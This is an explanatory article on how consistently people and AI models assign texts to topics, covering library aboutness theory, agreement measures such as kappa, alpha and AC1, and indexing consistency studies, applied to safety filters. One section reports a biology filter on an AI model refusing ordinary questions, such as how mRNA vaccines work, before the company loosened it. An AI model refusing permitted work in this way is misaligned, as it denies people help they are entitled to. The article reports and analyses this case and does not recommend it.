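# How consistently people and AI models assign texts to topics, and what this means for safety filters

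## What it means for a text to belong to a topic

Topic classification means sorting texts by what they are about. Librarians have argued for more than a century over how to do it. Social scientists do it when they code newspaper articles, and some AI companies now use programs to classify incoming requests so that they can handle questions on sensitive subjects differently. People often give the same text different labels, and so do AI models. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, but much of it arises because the idea of a topic is less definite than everyday talk suggests.

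People can understand a text correctly and still assign it to different topics, because they are sorting it for different purposes. For example, someone might ask a chatbot, "How do manufacturers grow influenza virus in tanks of animal cells to make a vaccine, and why do some strains grow poorly?" A hospital librarian who collects questions for doctors would file this under medicine, a virology department would file it under virology, and an engineer at a vaccine plant would file it under manufacturing. A biosecurity officer might file it under biological risk, because someone who can grow virus in bulk has one of the skills needed to misuse it.

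### Wilson's argument

Library and information science uses the word "aboutness" for what a text is about. Hjørland, in *Subject (of documents)*, credits Robert Fairthorne with bringing the word into the field in 1969. Different people give the same document different subjects, and some later writers preferred "aboutness" to "subject" because they hoped to avoid this problem. Hjørland argues that people disagree about aboutness just as easily, so he treats "subject", "topic" and "aboutness" as synonyms.

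The classic argument that this problem is fundamental comes from Patrick Wilson, a former librarian and philosophy teacher who taught cataloguing at Berkeley's library school. In *Two Kinds of Power* (1968), he asked how someone who must give a text one place in a scheme decides which place. *Patrick Wilson* (White, 2019) reviews the four methods he considered and the flaw he found in each. The methods quickly lead to different answers on the vaccine question.

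One method is to look for the author's purpose. The request mentions making a vaccine, which suggests that its topic is medicine. But authors can have several purposes or misstate them, and someone who wanted the virus for something else would have good reason to mention a vaccine.

Another way to identify a text's topic is to ask what stands out from the background. A virologist will probably notice the strains, and an engineer will probably notice the tanks. Wilson commented that "we cannot expect that everyone's attention will be dominated by the same things".

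Counting references can point to the wrong topic, though it looks more objective. In the request, the virus comes up twice, as "virus" and "strains", and the vaccine only once, so the count favours virology. Wilson's counterexample was a history of events in Petrograd that constantly mentions the city but is really about a succession of people and what they did. The right term may also be missing from the text, as "biology" is from the request.

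The last method is to find a rule that connects all the parts of the text. For the vaccine question, the rule might be "whatever affects how much virus a plant can produce", which would make the topic manufacturing. The reader supplies this rule, which Wilson called "a piece of artistry on our part".

So a 22-word text has three topics, depending on the method, and each method is reasonable. Wilson concluded that the notion of a text's subject is indeterminate, meaning that in some cases nobody could decide, even in principle, which of two equally precise descriptions gives the subject, or whether the text has two subjects. He argued that readers therefore can't reliably predict what texts shelved together by subject have in common, as they could if librarians sorted by some definite feature. Some texts shelved elsewhere would have been put in the same place under a different method, and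 they may resemble the texts there more closely than those texts resemble each other, even if nobody made a mistake.

White thinks this critique applies best to cataloguing whole books, and that indexing scientific journals from a fixed list of terms is probably more predictable. In practice, many texts are also easy to classify, and Wilson knew that working librarians have no time to dwell on the alternatives.

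None of the four methods leads to the label "biological risk", which depends on what the text would be useful for. Wilson imagined two reference works with identical headings. The Catalog lists each text under the heading that best describes its subject, while the Bibliographical Encyclopedia lists it under the topic whose serious study it would help most. He suggested that someone studying how young children form concepts might get nothing from writings on that subject and a lot from writings on chimpanzees. A risk label works like the Encyclopedia because whoever assigns it has to judge what an answer would help a person do. Wilson had little hope for this kind of filing on a large scale, because it means "guessing about future utilities, and people are not very good at doing this".

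### What a purpose and a written scheme can settle

Hjørland finds Wilson's position unacceptably agnostic, and unnecessary. He argues that people attribute a subject to a document to make certain uses of it easier, so a good label draws distinctions that matter for those uses. A feminist library that buys a book on Napoleon presumably wants it for its information about women of the time, and should index it accordingly. Ronald Fisher's 1921 paper "Studies in crop variation" belongs under crop variation in an agricultural index, but statisticians value it for its methods, so an index for them should list it under experimental design. If Hjørland is right, we should expect consistency only from people who follow the same policy.

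A policy for assigning topics needs to be written down. A category scheme is the set of topics from which people choose labels, along with any definitions of those topics, and a codebook is the written instructions for when each category applies. Even a crude rule helps, such as the Library of Congress's instruction that cataloguers assign headings only for topics that make up at least 20% of a work. A codebook for chatbot requests could define biology as covering any request that cannot be answered well without knowledge of living things or viruses. The vaccine question would then count as biology, regardless of what stands out in it.

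There is some evidence that written schemes can give topic assignments a clear right and wrong. *Consistency in Knowledge Organization* (Hjørland, 2006) describes a 1993 study by Svenonius and McGarry, who hypothesized that assigning Library of Congress headings has a clear right and wrong at least 80% of the time. After examining 100 books, they concluded that objectivity is possible, and they asked for more notes on the scope of each heading, better cross-references and better training. The sample is small, and even if the hypothesis is correct, up to a fifth of cases may have no clear answer.

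Wilson and his critics may disagree less than they seem to. He complained mainly that cataloguers had no rules tying a heading to anything definite, and he wrote that a reader cannot tell what a text's place means without knowing the rules of assignment. A codebook supplies some of these rules, but it cannot cover every case. Wilson observed that any list of instructions for judging which passages are important enough to index has to end with "and so forth". The biology rule above is incomplete in the same way. It settles the vaccine question but not a question about which steel to use for the tanks, because a good answer might or might not need to mention what the cells tolerate.

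### One category or several

Some of the disagreement over the vaccine question would disappear if people could give it more than one label. With single-label assignment, each text gets one category, so people have to choose between medicine, virology and manufacturing. Two people who understand the question the same way can still choose differently, because one puts its medical side first and the other its industrial side. With multi-label assignment, people decide yes or no for each category separately, so both could choose all three.

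*A framework for evaluating automatic indexing or classification* (Golub, Soergel and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes subject classification from subject indexing. Classification typically gives a document one class, so that similar documents sit together for browsing. Indexing typically gives it 3 to 20 terms, so that people can find it in many ways. Allowing several labels does not remove disagreement. Indexers (the librarians or database workers who assign subject terms) tend to pick the same first term for a document's main subject and to diverge as they add more. When adding terms, they have to decide how minor a topic can be and still count, which is a matter of policy. Golub and colleagues point out that a term can be correct in a system meant to record minor topics but an error in one that records only major ones.

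Agreement also depends on the size of the vocabulary. A short list of classes might offer "medicine", "biology", "engineering" and "other", while a large vocabulary might offer "influenza vaccines", "viral vaccines", "cell culture", "virus cultivation" and thousands more. Two indexers who both think the request is about making influenza vaccine in cells could easily choose different terms, and the more terms there are, the less likely their choices are to match. Low agreement may therefore be weak evidence that they understood the text differently. So results from large library vocabularies do not apply directly to a program that only decides whether a text is about biology.

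### Getting the same answer and getting the right one

An annotator is a person or model that assigns labels to texts. Librarians have long distinguished agreement between indexers from one indexer's consistency over time. With AI models, there are two more kinds of agreement to distinguish.

- Between people: two annotators read the vaccine question and both choose biology.
- Within one person: the same annotator chooses biology today and again next month.
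- Between models: two different language models choose biology when they get the same codebook.
- Within one model: a single model chooses biology on repeated runs, and also when someone rephrases the codebook or the request, say with "cultivate" in place of "grow".

High agreement of one kind does not imply high agreement of another. Two virologists might each label texts consistently for years, yet always disagree with each other about which borderline texts count as medicine. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its labels can vary between runs on identical input. Turning the randomness off makes the runs match, but the model may still give a different label when the wording of the input changes.

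All four kinds concern reliability, which means getting the same answer again, rather than validity, which means getting the right answer. A program that files every text containing the word "virus" under biology is perfectly reliable, but it will misfile questions about computer viruses. William Cooper pointed out in 1969 that human indexers can also be consistently bad, for instance if they have all learned to rely too much on titles. Golub and colleagues describe high consistency as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

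Validity requires a correct answer, which is harder to establish for a topic than for the boiling point of a liquid. Golub and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40 people judged whether a program had put web pages in the correct class. For a number of pages, different participants rated the same class correct, partly correct and incorrect, despite detailed instructions. An answer can be wrong when a codebook settles the case, but when it doesn't and two careful annotators disagree, there must be some other reason to call one of them mistaken.

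### Counting errors

A topic filter is an automated check that blocks, reroutes or escalates text because of its subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes one type, a smaller AI system that detects when someone asks the company's Fable 5 model for a restricted biology task. To score a filter, its makers need a reference label for each text: the label that they treat as correct, whether or not it is. Suppose that a biology filter checks 10,000 requests, with these (invented) results:

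| Reference label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not biology | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that belong to the category (1,000 of 10,000, or 10%). Recall is the share of the category's items that the filter flags (900 of 1,000, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category (900 of 1,350, or about 67%). The false positive rate is the share of items outside the category that the filter flags (450 of 9,000, or 5%).

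It is easy to confuse the last two. This filter has a false positive rate of 5%, and yet a third of its flags are wrong, because there are so many more requests outside biology than inside it. The relation is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If biology made up only 1% of requests, the same filter, with the same recall and false positive rate, would flag 90 biology requests and 495 others. Its precision would fall to about 15%.

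The figures also change when the codebook changes. Suppose that 200 of the 450 wrongly flagged requests are like the vaccine question and are labeled medicine in the reference set. Someone then rewrites the codebook so that these requests count as biology, and no other label changes. Precision rises from 67% to 81% and the false positive rate drops from 5% to about 2.8%, even though the filter has flagged the same requests as before.

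### Topic, harm and refusal

A company has to make several separate decisions about a request, including whether it is about biology, whether an answer would be dangerous, and whether the model should refuse.

The vaccine question is about biology under almost any codebook. Whether it is dangerous depends on how much detail an answer would give and what the asker could do with it. Biology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves legitimate and harmful ends. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) quotes the company's warning that model abilities such as guiding laboratory experiments drive progress and could also help people recreate biological threats. Two annotators could agree on the topic and still disagree about the danger, because judging danger requires the kind of forecast that Wilson thought people make badly.

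A filter can use topic as a stand-in for harm, and Anthropic's largely did when Fable 5 launched in June 2026. The Verge found that the model would not explain how messenger-RNA vaccines work, according to *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家. The filter was right that the question was about biology, but Anthropic describes blocks on legitimate biology questions as false positives, which makes sense only if the reference label is something like "dangerous" and not "biology". Anthropic accepted these false positives at first because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and by August it had cut its biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The choice of label greatly affects the filter's score. If 5 of the 1,350 flagged requests in the table were dangerous, its precision would be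 67% as a detector of biology and under 0.4% as a detector of danger.

Refusal depends on more than the text of a request. A refusal policy, the rules and trained behaviour that decide which requests a model declines, has to weigh the harm of turning away a vaccine engineer against the harm of helping someone who is lying about being one. It can also use facts about the person who asks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "account trust signals" among the things the company is building into its safeguards, so the same question about growing influenza virus could get an answer on one account and not on another. An annotator who sees only the question can label its topic but lacks some of the information that such a policy would use.

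## How agreement is measured

Researchers measure agreement by having two or more annotators label the same texts separately, then comparing the labels. The choice of measure matters a great deal for rare topics, where the same labels can score 0.40 on one common measure and 0.97 on another.

### Lists of subject terms

Indexers usually give a document several terms, so two indexers' lists can partly match. Hooper's 1965 measure is the number of shared terms divided by the number of distinct terms in the two lists combined. Rolling's 1981 measure is twice the number of shared terms divided by the combined length of the two lists.

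Suppose one indexer gives an article 10 terms, another gives it 8, and 6 terms appear on both lists. Together they used 12 different terms (10 + 8 − 6), so Hooper's measure is 6/12, or 50%. Rolling's is (2 × 6)/(10 + 8) = 12/18, or 67%.

If H is Hooper's measure for a document, Rolling's is 2H/(1 + H). Rolling's is therefore higher unless the lists match completely or not at all, so a consistency figure means little until we know which measure produced it. In *Interindexer consistency in PsychINFO*, Leininger (2000) applied both measures to 60 records that had been processed twice by mistake in a psychology database. Overall consistency was 49% on Hooper's measure and 63% on Rolling's.

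Neither measure counts the terms that both indexers left out. This makes sense for a vocabulary of thousands of terms, because two people who both leave "bridge design" off an article about influenza haven't shown that they understand the article the same way. Neither measure corrects for matches that happen by chance, either. Such matches are rare when indexers choose from thousands of terms, but common when the only choices are "biology" and "not biology".

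### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand, but *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) explains that it is hard to compare across studies because chance agreement varies. Two annotators who choose at random between two categories will agree half the time, but with three categories only a third of the time. Chance agreement is also higher when one category is very common. If both annotators put 95% of items in the same category, choosing the items at random, they will agree on about 90.5% of all items.

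Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators check 1,000 messages for biology. Both flag the same 20 messages, each flags 15 more that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 950. They agree on 970 messages, so percent agreement is 97%.

Each annotator flagged 35 messages, or 3.5%. To find the agreement expected by chance, imagine that they had flagged messages at that rate without reading them. Both would flag a given message with probability 0.035 × 0.035, or about 0.1%, and both would pass it with probability 0.965 × 0.965, or about 93.1%. They would therefore agree on about 93.2% of messages. Kappa is the part of the remaining 6.8 percentage points that the real annotators achieved:

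kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.970 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

### What Fleiss, Krippendorff and Gwet changed

Fleiss' kappa allows more than two annotators. The observed agreement on a message is the share of annotator pairs who agree about it, so if two out of three people flag a message, its observed agreement is one third. To calculate the agreement expected by chance, Fleiss pooled everyone's labels to get a single flagging rate, whereas Cohen used a separate rate for each annotator.

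This second change rarely makes much difference. In the example, both annotators flag 35 messages, so the two kappas are identical. If one annotator had made all 30 unshared flags, Cohen's kappa would be 0.559 and Fleiss' would be 0.556. Artstein and Poesio still recommend pooling for testing whether a codebook would give the same results with other annotators. With separate rates, some of the disagreement between a strict annotator and a lenient one is attributed to chance and doesn't lower kappa.

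Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), Krippendorff's own guide, alpha is 0 when annotators cannot tell the items apart or label them at random. With plain categories, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa, and in the example both are 0.56. But unlike with kappa, researchers can use alpha when some annotators have skipped some items, and they can treat some disagreements as worse than others. If the labels are "harmless", "borderline" and "dangerous", they might count a disagreement between "harmless" and "dangerous" in full and one between "harmless" and "borderline" as half. Researchers choose these weights themselves, and different weights give different alphas for the same labels.

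Kilem Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumed that annotators are sure about some items and flip a coin on the rest. Coin flips match half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of items on which somebody guessed. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimated it as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the annotators flag, reasoning that an even split between the categories may be a sign of guessing. The estimate is 100% when annotators flag half the items. In the example it is 13.5%, so chance agreement is about 6.8% and AC1 is (0.970 − 0.068) / (1 − 0.068), or 0.97.

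### Why kappa is low for rare topics

Now suppose that biology is a common topic. Both annotators flag 485 of the 1,000 messages, each flags 15 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 485. They disagree about 30 messages, as before, so percent agreement is still 97%, but kappa is 0.94.

Thirty disagreements are a much worse result when the topic is rare, because chance would produce fewer disagreements. If two people each flag 500 of 1,000 messages at random, they will disagree on about 500, and 30 is only 6% of that. If they each flag 35, they will disagree on only about 68, and 30 is 44% of that.

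| Measure | Rare topic (35 flags each) | Common topic (500 flags each) | Rare topic, flags placed at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Messages that both flag | 20 | 485 | about 1 |
| Percent agreement | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa, alpha | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Hooper's measure, for flagged messages | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Rolling's measure, for flagged messages | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

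Artstein and Poesio show that when a category is rare and disagreements are few, kappa is approximately the share of one annotator's flags that the other confirms. Here that share is 20 out of 35, or 0.57.

People who build safety filters need to know whether annotators flag the same dangerous requests. Percent agreement is a poor measure of this because such requests are rare. If two annotators each flagged one message in a thousand, and never the same one, they would still agree on 99.8% of messages.

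The same thing happens with real data. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18. One vet rejected two dogs and the other rejected seven, but only one dog was rejected by both. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that the 53 agreements were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

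### The dispute over low kappas

Statisticians disagree about whether kappa is misleading in such cases. Many papers call the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, and some recommend AC1 instead of kappa.

Critics of kappa object mainly to how it models chance agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (2024) summarizes the complaint that the "always guess" model is unrealistic. Annotators may pass most messages because they can see that most are harmless, and kappa does not account for this expertise.

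In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge online which of several bars was longest. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which answers were wrong and could estimate how many matching answers came from guessing. They subtracted those matches from the observed agreement and called the result true reliability. They then assembled the answers into 384 sessions of 100 paired judgments, varying the difficulty, the number of categories and how evenly the items were spread across them. When 99% of items belonged to one category, true reliability averaged 0.56 and AC1 averaged 0.62, but kappa and alpha averaged about 0.04. Across all sessions, percent agreement predicted true reliability best, although it was 13 points too high on average.

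Defenders of kappa reply that a low value correctly indicates unreliable labeling. Artstein and Poesio accept that annotators can label most items correctly and still get a low kappa, but they argue that reliability means being able to tell categories apart. When one category is very common, annotators can often agree and be right without being able to do this, so the test of reliability is whether they agree on the rare category.

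Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, also object to AC1 itself. Its chance term, 2p(1 − p), is the rate at which two random annotators would *disagree*, so AC1 rises as a category gets rarer, even though agreement by chance becomes more common. In one of their examples, two annotators each say "yes" to 90% of items and disagree as often as those rates allow. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. The last column of the table shows the same problem, where annotators who flag messages without reading them get an AC1 of 0.93.

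Kappa's critics and defenders are right about different quantities. Suppose two annotators are each correct 90% of the time, on a topic that makes up 1% of messages. Each will wrongly flag about eleven messages for every one they flag correctly, and kappa will be about 0.07. Zhao and colleagues could fairly say that this figure poorly describes how well the annotators judge messages, but it is a good guide to how far anyone should rely on their flags. A filter that looks for rare dangerous requests needs reliable flags, so kappa's defenders have the better case there.

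Recent papers on AI often favor AC1, sometimes too quickly. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o model, two people checked 1,482 posts for ten themes, several of them rare. Average agreement was 94.9%, AC1 was 0.93, and kappa and alpha were both around 0.51. The paper uses AC1 as its main measure because it "better reflects the underlying reliability" for the rarest themes. But random flagging can also produce an AC1 of 0.93, so this score doesn't show that the two people recognized the same rare posts.

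*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects reports of AI harms from social media, calls kappa "heavily deflated" because it fell to 0.000 where one annotator gave every item the same label. Zero seems right, because an annotator who uses only one label has not shown that they can tell the categories apart. AC1, by contrast, would be 0.96 in the 1,000-message example if one annotator flagged 35 messages and the other flagged none.

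Some samples can't show whether judges can tell two categories apart. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) had five judges decide whether prompts asked for code or for knowledge. In one collection, the consensus was "code" for all 320 prompts, and average agreement was 98.9%. The paper reasonably calls kappa uninformative here, but percent agreement has the same limitation, because a collection with no clear requests for knowledge can't show whether the judges would recognize one.

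The simplest remedy is to report agreement on each category separately, as Kowalska and colleagues suggest. Positive agreement is twice the number of items that both annotators flag, divided by the total number of flags, which is Rolling's measure applied to flags. Negative agreement is the same calculation for the items they pass. In the 1,000-message example, positive agreement is 57% and negative agreement is 98%, which shows that the annotators agree about what to pass but often disagree about what to flag.

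### Several labels at once

Under a multi-label scheme, annotators' choices can match in part, as indexers' lists do. Suppose a scheme has ten categories and one annotator labels the vaccine question biology and medicine, while another labels it biology and manufacturing. Both chose biology and both left out seven other categories, so they agreed on eight of the ten decisions, a Hamming agreement of 80%. On Hooper's measure, also known as the Jaccard index, they score one third. If the scheme had 100 categories, Hamming agreement would rise to 98% and Hooper's measure would stay the same.

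Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, argue that the choice of measure should depend on what it means to leave a category out. An aircraft engineer checking a list of possible defects decides that most of them are absent, so it makes sense to count the boxes that two engineers both leave empty as agreement. If annotators only pick the categories that come to mind, a measure of overlap is more informative. One such measure, MASI, starts from the Jaccard index and lowers the score further when neither annotator's set contains the other's. To correct any of these measures for chance, researchers can use that measure to define disagreement in Krippendorff's alpha.

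The correction for chance can matter more than the measure of overlap. In Menzner and Leidner's worked example, three annotators looked for 31 types of bias in four sentences from news articles. Hamming agreement was 91% and AC1 was 0.90, but a coefficient almost identical to alpha was only 0.23. The annotators never used 20 of the 31 types. With those removed, AC1 fell to 0.65 and the other coefficient stayed at 0.23. Four sentences are too few to show how reliable the annotators were, but a designer could raise AC1 just by adding categories that nobody uses.

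A single agreement figure for a whole scheme can conceal low agreement on one category. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025), which extends Fleiss' kappa to items with several categories and to categories arranged in a hierarchy, advises researchers to calculate and check an agreement value for each category.

### Customary thresholds

The best-known scale for interpreting kappa comes from a 1977 paper by Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values of 0 or less poor, values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch offered the scale as a useful guide but acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

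Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter than Landis and Koch's. In the usual version, 0.80 or more indicates good reliability, and values between 0.667 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio trace this rule to a 1980 book in which Krippendorff proposed the lower limit very cautiously. He later wrote that even 0.80 is "a pretty low standard". After reviewing a decade of practice in their field, Artstein and Poesio called choosing an adequate level "little more than a black art". The kappa of 0.56 in the 1,000-message example is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low for even a tentative conclusion under Krippendorff's rule.

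Papers from 2026 give further reasons to distrust fixed thresholds. Kowalska and colleagues warn against comparing kappas from data with different prevalence, and using a fixed threshold encourages that comparison. Menzner and Leidner point out that the lowest possible score also varies. When three annotators choose between two categories, at least two of them must agree on each item. In their bias example, given how rarely the annotators used each label, AC1 could not have fallen below 0.83, so a score of 0.90 is much less impressive than it looks. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, adds that scores on different measures are not always comparable, and reports a proposal to judge agreement on subjective tasks by whether repeating the study gives similar results.

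Thresholds for single annotators can also be too strict for a panel, because averaging partly cancels out individual errors. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), alpha for one annotator's grades was 0.57, below Krippendorff's threshold. The study relied instead on panel averages, which had a reliability of 0.80 on a related measure.

A better approach is to start from how much error a particular use can tolerate. In *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018) took 300 time measurements by experts and added different amounts of error to simulate 4,900 less accurate evaluators. This let them work out how much error goes with a given level of agreement. The makers of a topic filter could similarly decide how many missed or mistaken flags they can accept, then find the level of agreement that requires.

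### Confidence intervals

An agreement score from a small sample can be far from the score a larger sample would give. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), three annotators decided whether newspaper articles were about uncertainty over economic policy. For one pair, who shared 40 articles, kappa was 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.73, which ranges from slight to substantial agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. For all three pairs and 120 articles, kappa was 0.74, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.85.

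Researchers often calculate a confidence interval for an agreement score by bootstrapping. They draw items at random from their sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new sample of the same size, and then recalculate the score. They repeat this thousands of times and take the range of the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. If the items come in groups, such as several messages from one conversation, they should draw whole groups. Messages in a group tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent usually makes the interval too narrow.

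For rare topics, even a large sample can leave a wide confidence interval for kappa. In the 1,000-message example, a standard formula gives an interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.70. The interval is wide because almost all the information comes from the 50 messages that at least one annotator flagged.

Krippendorff advised choosing a sample in which each category appears often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. At a flagging rate of 3.5%, this requires about 4,100 messages, and at 0.1% it requires five million. Labeling five million messages by hand is impractical, so a study of a rare topic has to add extra messages that are likely to belong to it. This raises the prevalence and usually kappa, so the result describes the enriched sample and may overstate agreement on ordinary traffic.

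## How consistently indexers assign subjects

Researchers have compared indexers with each other since the 1950s, and two trained indexers usually share fewer than half of their terms. *Inter-indexer consistency studies, 1954-1975* (Leonard, 1977) reviewed 34 studies, and Karen Markey reviewed 25 in 1984. *Johdonmukaisuuden laskeminen tiedon tallennuksen ja haun tutkimuksessa* (Iivonen, 1993), a Finnish article on calculating consistency, reports that average consistency ranged from 12.6% to 65% in Leonard's review and from 4% to 82% in Markey's, but was mostly about 30% to 40%.

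### Documents indexed twice by accident

The best-known study, *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE* (Funk and Reid, 1983), compared the two sets of terms assigned to 760 articles that the US National Library of Medicine had indexed twice by mistake. The articles came from 42 journal issues in MEDLINE, the library's database of medical articles. Indexers chose the terms from a controlled vocabulary (a fixed list of permitted terms) called Medical Subject Headings, or MeSH. They were doing their ordinary work and had no reason to take special care.

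Agreement depended heavily on the type of term. *12 years on* (2017), a paper about the library's indexing software, lists Funk and Reid's results on Hooper's measure. Consistency was 74.7% for checktags, a short list of routine attributes such as whether a study's subjects were human, male or female. It was 56.6% for place names and 48.2% for main headings, which describe what an article is about. At 48.2%, two indexers who each assign ten main headings share six or seven.

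Indexers agreed more about an article's central concepts than about its minor ones. They agreed less when they attached a subheading to a main heading, for example to specify the side effects of a vaccine, because both parts then had to match. Terms for anatomy, organisms and chemicals were unusually common in articles that were indexed consistently, while terms for techniques, psychology and health care were unusually common in articles that were not. An article's length and language made no difference. Funk and Reid thought MEDLINE was probably the state of the art in human indexing, so bad working practices probably don't explain the low figures.

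Indexers also agreed most on checktags in Leininger's 60 duplicate records from the psychology database PsycINFO, at 66% on Hooper's measure against 49% overall. They also gave each record a classification code for an area of psychology, with a consistency of only 44% on Hooper's measure and 45% on Rolling's. The two measures come this close only when nearly all pairs either match completely or don't match at all, so the indexers must have put about half of the records in entirely different classes. Choosing a class is closer to what a topic filter does than choosing a list of terms, and the PsycINFO indexers were no more consistent at it.

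Consistency was lower in LILACS, a health database to which almost 600 libraries in Latin America and the Caribbean contribute. Moreno Fernández, Izquierdo Alonso and colleagues searched it for records with the term "Mexico" and found 97 pairs of duplicate records (*Consistency between indexers in the LILAC database*, 2013). Mean consistency was 31.6% on Hooper's measure and 43.2% on Rolling's, and it would have been lower without "Mexico", which nearly all the records shared. Median consistency on Hooper's measure was 50% when both records came from the same country and 17% when they came from different countries. All the libraries use the same thesaurus (a controlled vocabulary that also shows how its terms are related), so a common vocabulary evidently doesn't remove differences in local practice.

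### Two institutions with the same vocabulary

*A Study of Indexing Consistency* (Tonta, 1991) compared the subject headings that the Library of Congress and the British Library gave to 82 titles published in 1987. Both libraries used the Library of Congress's list of headings, and the titles were about library and information science, which cataloguers presumably know well. Even so, consistency on Hooper's measure was only 16%. These headings can have several parts, so two cataloguers may agree on the main part and still fail to match exactly. When Tonta counted partial matches, consistency rose to 36%.

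Consistency was similarly low between two agricultural databases. *Indexing Consistency* (Reich and Biever, 1991) compared how the US National Agricultural Library and Britain's Commonwealth Agricultural Bureaux indexed the same 236 journal articles, using a thesaurus of 48,000 terms. Consistency was 24% for articles from an agronomy journal and 45% for those from an animal nutrition journal. These figures use Rolling's formula; Hooper's measure would give about 13% and 29%.

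In many of the mismatches, the indexers agreed on what an article was about but used different terms. One agency wrote "planting date" where the other wrote "sowing date", and "crop density" where the other wrote "plant density". For one article, the British indexers used the collective term "rumen gases", while the Americans named the three gases. House rules also differed. The American library told its indexers to use a crop's scientific name before harvest and its common name afterwards, contrary to the thesaurus's instructions.

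Pictures are no easier to index consistently than text. *Inter‐indexer consistency in graphic materials indexing at the National Library of Wales* (Vaughan Hughes and Rafferty, 2011) compared the subject terms that different indexers assigned to the same images. Consistency ranged from 10.8% to 48.0% and was similar for photographs and other images.

### What raises and lowers consistency

When indexers use a large vocabulary, some of their disagreement is only about wording. In a 1989 experiment, Iivonen found that indexers agreed considerably more about which concepts to index than about which terms to use for them. Removing the fixed vocabulary does not solve this, because indexers can then use any synonym they like. In a 1981 British project, 16 volunteers indexed material from *New Scientist* in their own words, and no term was used by all of them.

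The structure of a vocabulary may matter as well as its size. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva (2011), in *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency*, gave 63 people three abstracts to index with one of three vocabularies that had the same terms. One was a plain list with synonyms marked, the second was a thesaurus that added the relations between terms, and the third also had a note explaining each term. Average consistency was 39.5% with the list, about 28% with the thesaurus and 29.8% with the third vocabulary.

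That result is disappointing for anyone who hopes that better definitions will produce agreement, as Svenonius and McGarry did when they asked for more notes on the scope of headings. Michèle Hudon had already found in 1998 that definitions did not make novices more consistent overall, though they seemed to help with main terms in seven of twelve documents. Neither experiment rules out a benefit for people who have had time to learn the definitions, because Hudon tested novices and Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva's participants had never used the vocabularies before.

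Their results on experience are also mixed. Professionals were much more consistent than students with the plain list (56% against 34%) but less consistent with the explained terms (24% against 32%). Only three professionals used each vocabulary, so one unusual person could have produced either difference.

Assigning more terms usually lowers consistency. The two agencies Reich and Biever studied agreed on a similar number of terms per article for both journals, 2.2 for agronomy and 2.6 for animal nutrition. But each agency assigned about nine terms to an agronomy article and about six to a nutrition article, so a smaller proportion of the agronomy terms matched. Moreno Fernández and colleagues also found lower consistency in records with more terms, although the correlation was weak (−0.27 on Hooper's measure).

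In the Welsh study, by contrast, consistency tended to rise with the number of terms. This may be because its indexers assigned only 3.8 terms per image on average. If a picture has five obvious subjects and two people each name two, they can easily choose different ones. Naming more would make their lists overlap more, at least until they ran out of obvious subjects.

Software that suggests terms can make indexers more consistent. *12 years on* summarizes a 1981 study of 50 MEDLINE articles in which consistency was 39% for manual indexing and 43% for indexing with a computer. Hollie White, Craig Willis and Jane Greenberg reported in 2014 that information professionals chose keywords more consistently when they used HIVE, a program that suggests terms from several controlled vocabularies. But people who see the same suggestions may agree only because they accept them, whether or not the suggestions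 are good.

### Why the figures do not make a league table

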